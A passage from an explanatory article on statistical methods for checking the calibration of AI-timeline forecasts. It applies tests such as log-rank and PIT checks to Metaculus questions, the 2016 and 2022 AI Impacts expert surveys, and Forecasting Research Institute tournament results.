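where Z is a standard normal variable shared by all the questions, $U_i$ is a separate one for each question, and r is the correlation between scores. The event happens by the cutoff if the score is at or below $\Phi^{-1}(c_i)$, the point that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $c_i$. Each forecast probability therefore stays correct on average, but a low Z makes many events happen together. The checker can then simulate critical values from these scores, as for independent questions.

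The checker still has to choose r, remembering that outcomes are less correlated than scores. For events with a probability of 0.2, an outcome correlation of 0.2 requires a score correlation of about 0.36. One period of history gives only one value of Z, so r can't be estimated reliably from the data. Reporting the p-value for several values of r, such as 0, 0.1 and 0.3, is more honest than picking one.

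### Tests that waste the least power

With few events, the choice of test makes a large difference. If the true hazard ratio is constant, a single overall comparison of observed and expected events puts all the evidence into one number. A test with ten bins can detect errors of many shapes, but its critical value is 18.3 on ten degrees of freedom, compared with 3.84 on one for the single comparison.

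By the usual chi-squared approximation, A-calibration with ten bins has only 43% power at the sample size that gives one overall comparison 80%. To detect a hazard ratio of 2 with 80% power, the overall comparison needs 17 events, while A-calibration needs about 20 with two bins, 27 with five and 34 with ten. These figures assume that the bins cover only the part of the scale where the checker can observe events, and the approximation is rough when each bin has only one or two expected events.

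D-calibration does even worse on young questions. Suppose seven events happen among the ten questions with cutoff levels of 0.2, with three PIT values below 0.1 and four between 0.1 and 0.2. A calibrated forecaster would see seven or more events less than one time in a thousand, but the ten-bin statistic is 16.1, below the critical value of 16.9, so the forecaster passes the test. Drawing random PIT values for open questions doesn't fix the low power. In simulations by Li and colleagues, goodness-of-fit tests on such values had the correct size but were less powerful than a traditional test.

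Tests that look for any kind of error can be weak even when every question has resolved. Covington and Miller drew samples of 200 values from six distributions with a local bump or gap. Four standard tests had power ranging from 11% to 84%, while a test designed for the exact distribution had power close to 100%. Checkers don't know the exact error in advance, but the most plausible error in date forecasts is usually a general tendency to be early or late, which the overall count is designed to detect. At low cutoff levels, the count at the cutoff works almost as well as the log-rank test.

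A checker who wants to detect miscalibration in only one direction can use a one-sided test, which needs 13 events instead of 17 for a hazard ratio of 2. Valentin recommends one-sided tests for safety checks in which only overconfidence is dangerous. The checker has to choose the direction before anyone sees the outcomes, because choosing it afterwards doubles the false-rejection rate.

### Intervals, pooling and nearer dates

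When power is low, an interval for the hazard ratio is more useful than a pass-or-fail result because it shows which errors the data can rule out. With $d$ events, the approximate 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by a factor of $e^{1.96/\sqrt{d}}$ to the estimate multiplied by that factor. The factor is 2.1 for seven events, 1.6 for 17 and 1.2 for 100. A forecaster who passes with seven events and an estimate of 1 could still be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

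Pooling separate sets of questions narrows the interval. *Meta‐Analysis Using Time‐to‐Event Data*, a tutorial on combining medical studies, explains how to calculate hazard ratios from observed and expected counts. For date forecasts, the checker can add up the counts. Suppose one set has 7 events against 4 expected and another has 8 against 4.5. The intervals for their ratios run from 0.83 to 3.7 and from 0.89 to 3.6. Both include 1, so neither set rules out calibration. Together they have 15 events against 8.5 expected, a ratio of 1.76 with an interval from 1.06 to 2.9, which excludes 1. The sets must not share events, and the pooled ratio measures only an average error, which may not apply to either set if their true ratios differ.

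Questions with nearer dates produce events sooner. At a hazard ratio of 2, a question with a cutoff level of 0.6 has an 84% chance of resolving by the cutoff, compared with 36% for one with a level of 0.2, so the formula gives about 20 questions instead of 46. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts about AI with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. But skill at short range may not carry over to long range, where evidence is scarce. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions on the site with a scorable forecast made five years before resolution.

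Nearer dates also let the checker repeat the test, which helps when questions share causes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, recommend testing forecasters on several periods that don't overlap. In their example, many questions about 2025 depend on who won the 2024 US presidential election, so a forecaster who guessed the winner would do well on all of them. They stress that the forecasts, as well as the outcomes, must come from different dates, so that each surprise of this kind affects only one period.

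With a correlation of 0.2 between questions from the same period, forty questions from one period provide about as much information as 4.5 independent ones. If the forecaster instead answers ten new questions in each of four periods, and surprises in one period are unrelated to those in the others, the forty provide about as much information as 14 independent ones. Periods may not be independent in AI, since a breakthrough in one can speed up progress in the next. But the forecaster can take that breakthrough into account when making the later forecasts, so only new surprises should count against those forecasts.

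## What have checks of AI-timeline forecasts found?

Published checks have had mixed results. As of 2021, forecasters on Metaculus's AI questions seemed to have expected events slightly too soon. As of 2023, forecasts from a 2016 survey of AI researchers looked about right on average, while forecasts from 2022 have mostly turned out too late. The published checks mostly count how many events had happened by one date, or how many came earlier than forecast. No published study appears to have applied D-calibration, A-calibration or a Kaplan–Meier check of PIT values to AI-timeline forecasts.

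### Metaculus's date questions in 2021

The 41 AI date questions mentioned earlier come from a 2021 analysis of all 259 Metaculus questions about AI. For each question, the analyst used the community forecast from a quarter of the way between the question's opening and closing. This rule is safe if Metaculus fixed the closing date in advance, but not if questions closed when their events happened.

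Seven of the 41 questions had resolved. Six of those seven events happened before the forecast's median date, and five of those six before its 25th percentile. If the seven PIT values had been equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of five or more falling below 0.25 would be 1.3%.

But the analyst recognised that questions already resolved by the time of the check tend to be those that resolved early. To correct for this, he sorted all 41 questions into bands by the forecast probability that they would have resolved by then. The expected numbers below follow from the edges of those bands.

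| Forecast probability of resolving by the check | Questions | Expected to resolve | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| All | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

The bands explain most of the apparent earliness. A question in the lowest band can only have resolved before its 25th percentile, so three of the five very early events had to be very early. The event in the next band had to come before its median. Only the other three of the seven events could have come after their medians, and one did.

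The seven events fall inside the expected range of 5.75 to 16, so the total doesn't show whether the dates were too early or too late. If every probability is set to the middle of its band, the forecasts imply 10.9 events, and a calibrated forecaster would see seven or fewer about 6% of the time. However, the analyst suspected that some questions in the lowest band had a probability below 1%, which would lower the expected number.

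The other three bands are easier to interpret. Four events occurred in them, and the forecasts imply at least 5.75. Even with every probability at the bottom of its band, a calibrated forecaster would see four or fewer events only 20% of the time. This is slight evidence that the community expected events too soon, but it depends on one question in the top band that, according to commenters, should already have resolved. Counting that question as a fifth event raises the 20% to 43%.

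The ratio of observed to expected events lies between 0.44 and 1.22, depending on where the probabilities fall within their bands. With seven events, sampling error adds roughly a factor of two in each direction, so the plausible range is about 0.2 to 2.6. Correlation between the questions would widen this range.

Some questions may also have been open only because nobody had resolved them. The writer of many of Metaculus's AI questions told the analyst that he planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but he had not done so 18 months later. If some of the events in those questions had already happened, the check undercounted them and made the forecast dates look too early.

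The same analysis covered 41 yes-or-no questions about whether a development would happen by a deadline, all with horizons under a year. The community's median probabilities implied an expected 17.5 developments, but only 11 happened. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see 11 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The analyst used only resolved questions, which can introduce Lehmann's surprisingly-early bias, but that bias makes events look too common, so it probably didn't cause the shortfall. When he used the probability given by a forecaster at the 25th percentile instead of the median, the chance of seeing 11 or fewer rose from 2.5% to 25%.

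On 16 questions about quantities, such as the number of papers on a topic, eight outcomes pointed to faster progress than forecast and eight to slower, so the forecasts were probably not biased in either direction. Only two outcomes fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution. A calibrated forecaster would see two or fewer about 0.2% of the time, so the forecasts were probably too narrow.

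### The 2016 survey, checked in 2023

In 2016, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or winning the World Series of Poker. For each task, some researchers gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of deciding to.

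Levermore (2023) checked the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He used the forecasts for five and a half years, to allow for the year in the definition, and compared them with what AI systems had publicly achieved. By his count, the experts expected about nine milestones to be met, and ten had been.

For a more exact expected total, we can interpolate linearly between the three points for each milestone and add up the probabilities at five and a half years. This gives 9.2 events, with a standard deviation of 2.2 if the milestones are independent. Ten events are therefore well within the range for a calibrated panel.

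Levermore also calculated Brier scores, for which lower is better. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 (0.27 elsewhere in his article) if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had divided every waiting time by 1.5. He concluded that the forecasts were fairly good and that people should be slightly more willing to rely on the experts' later dates.

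The number of milestones met, 10 of 32, supports Levermore's rejection of the altered dates. With the straight-line method, the later dates imply that about 5 would be met and the sooner ones about 15, and 10 is more than two standard deviations from each. The scores are weaker evidence that the experts knew which milestones would come first. Giving every milestone a 31% probability, the share that were met, would have scored 0.215, though nobody could have known that share in advance. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones once and got 0.31, but the average over all possible shuffles of his rounded probabilities is about 0.27.

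He rounded most probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%, so a milestone with a recorded forecast of 10% adds 0.81/32 to the score if it happened and 0.01/32 if it didn't. Changing the judgement of whether one such milestone happened moves the score by 0.025, half the gap between 0.21 and 0.26.

### Who decides whether a milestone has happened?

Levermore's 90% interval for the number of milestones met was 7 to 15. If seven were met, the original forecasts would still pass the count test, and so would the dates that were 1.5 times later. If 15 were met, the original forecasts would be rejected as too late, by 2.6 standard deviations. Uncertainty about how many milestones were met was therefore large enough to change the result, even without sampling error.

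The survey asked what labs could do, while Levermore recorded what they had done. No lab seems to have seriously tried to beat the best human players of the mobile game Angry Birds, although the experts had given a 90% chance that this would be feasible within six years. Labs may also have kept some achievements private. Both problems lower the observed count, so Levermore called his judgements conservative.

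Readers disputed some decisions about whether milestones had been met. The survey's Python milestone required a system to write a sorting program from a specification and some examples, and one reader objected that language models' training data already included such programs. Another pointed out that DeepMind's StarCraft system had beaten 99.8% of human players but not the champions. Levermore changed his mind about StarCraft and about a milestone for explaining moves in games, which raised the experts' score from 0.19 to 0.21. He also calculated that counting the high school essay milestone as met, because of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, would raise it to 0.24. The altered dates would then both score 0.29.

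The survey also produced different forecasts for the same milestone depending on how it asked the question. Researchers who gave a year for each probability put a 50% chance on AI writing a top-forty song within ten years. Others gave a probability for each year, and their median answer for ten years was only 27.5%. Levermore used the first set of answers because the second started at ten years and so couldn't be checked until 2026. A check of the first set doesn't show whether the second is calibrated.

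### Using the event dates

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded the same survey a few months later and gave a year for each milestone he considered met. By his account, the experts dated six milestones too early and six too late. But his table shows eight milestones that were not met by their median dates. The six that were met early all had a median date of 2026, so a comparison made in 2023 could include them only if they were met early.

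Comparing all 32 milestones with the forecasts for mid-2023 avoids this selection. The expected numbers again use straight lines between the survey's points.

| Median forecast date | Milestones | Expected by mid-2023 | Met by Alexander's grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 2025 | 13 | 8.3 | 5 |
| 2026 | 15 | 4.0 | 6 |
| 2036 or later | 4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All | 32 | 12.6 | 11 |

The total is close to the forecast, but milestones that the experts expected soon came late on average, while those they expected in 2026 came somewhat early. The shortfall among the near milestones is about two standard deviations, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had been fixed before the outcomes were known. The overdue milestones mostly involved games or robots, and the early ones were mostly language tasks. Levermore noticed the same split. The difference between what labs could do and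 what they had tried matters most for games.

These data allow a rough log-rank test, which no published check of the survey appears to include. The accumulated hazard implies 16.3 events, but 11 were observed (Z = −1.3, p = 0.19). The estimated hazard ratio is 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 1.2. Angry Birds alone contributes 2.3 of the expected events, because it was still open after the experts' 90% date.

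The result is weak evidence that the forecast dates were too early. Alexander also counts two milestones, transcribing speech and constructing new views of a scene from video, as met when grading the 2016 survey but as unmet when grading the 2022 survey. Treating both as unmet changes Z to −1.9, just short of the threshold for rejecting the forecasts as too early.

### The 2022 survey and ChatGPT

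AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Alexander found that nine milestones had happened earlier than the new panel forecast and none later. For eight of the nine, the panel had given less than a 10% chance of the event happening so soon. One of Levermore's readers dismissed the new milestone forecasts as worthless and suspected that the 2016 panel had been lucky.

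Three of the nine events had already happened before the survey. For example, a poker program had met one milestone in 2019, but the panel's median date for it was 2027. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated all the earlier tasks whether or not they thought AI had achieved them, as they explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The answers about these three events cast doubt on how well respondents knew the state of the field, but they can't be used to test forecasts of future events.

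The nine-to-nil score was also partly inevitable, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024. No event could have come after its median by the time Alexander checked in 2023.

That leaves six of the 29 milestones newly met within about a year. Even if every milestone had a 10% chance by then, a calibrated panel would see six or more met only 6% of the time, assuming independence. The panel's probabilities were probably lower on average, which makes the result more surprising. But Alexander's judges attributed five of the six to ChatGPT, so this is closer to one large surprise than to six independent ones.

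Alexander suggests that respondents may have chosen a number of years that sounded right for a task of a given difficulty, whatever the starting date. If they had given the same number of years in both surveys, every date would have moved six years later, but the median milestone moved three years. Respondents who answer this way will look accurate when progress matches their usual intervals and badly wrong when it speeds up.

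Grace and colleagues report that milestone forecasts moved again after ChatGPT. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. The date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

### What has resolved since

The 2016 survey's median answers imply that between 18 and 19 of the 32 milestones should be feasible after ten years, compared with the nine in Levermore's check. There appears to be no complete rescoring for 2026, nor any later scoring of the 2022 or 2023 survey.

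AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) would suit a PIT check well. It fitted a smooth distribution to each respondent's three answers and averaged the results, so a checker can read off F at any date instead of drawing lines between points. The anonymised answers are public. But half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years and half gave years for fixed probabilities. For human-level AI, the 50% date was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second, so an average of the two may describe neither group's beliefs.

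The best evidence since then comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

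One question was about the year in which AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and the experts 8.6%. If these are the probabilities that the event would happen by that date, the question's PIT values are very low, as they must be for any question that resolves at a low cutoff level.

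Three other AI questions asked what scores models would achieve on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. These avoid the selection problem because each has a score at its deadline, whether progress is fast or slow. The superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the achieved outcomes, and the experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If these are the chances of scores at least that high, Fisher's method for combining independent p-values gives 0.04 for the superforecasters and 0.28 for the experts. The superforecasters seem to have expected slower progress than occurred, while the experts' errors could be due to chance. The true significance is weaker because Fisher's method assumes the results are independent, and better language models raised all three scores.

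A later panel made a similar mistake about programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the institute says the final answer to the question can no longer be below 33%.

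Many important date questions are still open. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030.

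### Are forecasters too late, or is it too soon to tell?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that forecasts consistently underestimate near-term AI progress. Several results since 2022 support this. The benchmark questions were not affected by selection, and the forecasts on them all underestimated progress. The later panel also underestimated it, even though its members had seen several more years of progress. One unexpected advance could explain a single bad set of forecasts, but it is a less convincing explanation when forecasters update and are surprised again.

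The claim doesn't fit the older evidence. Fewer developments occurred than forecast on Metaculus's short-range questions, and most of the near milestones in the 2016 survey were overdue in 2023. The recent results also cover a narrow range of tasks. Better language models help with mathematics, coding and answering questions more directly than with folding laundry or running races. People who report on forecasting also naturally draw attention to large surprises, so a collection of striking examples overstates how often such surprises occur.

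The alternative view is that the sets are too small, too correlated and too selected to support a verdict. That is certainly true of the seven resolved Metaculus date questions, and it is also true of the 2022 survey's nine early milestones, because three were already met and ChatGPT accounted for most of the rest. No question about general human-level AI has resolved, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts can't have a track record of predicting it.

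This view is a weaker objection to the benchmark results, because each question had a fixed date and a measurable score. Correlation makes these results weaker evidence of a lasting bias, but scores still rose faster than most forecasters expected. The evidence is good enough to say that forecasts of language-model benchmarks since 2022 have tended to predict slower progress than occurred.

The benchmark results don't show that forecasters also date human-level AI too late. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Levermore likewise found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over decades. Moving every long-range AI date earlier because of the benchmark results assumes that long-range forecasts have the same error, which no resolved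 question has tested.
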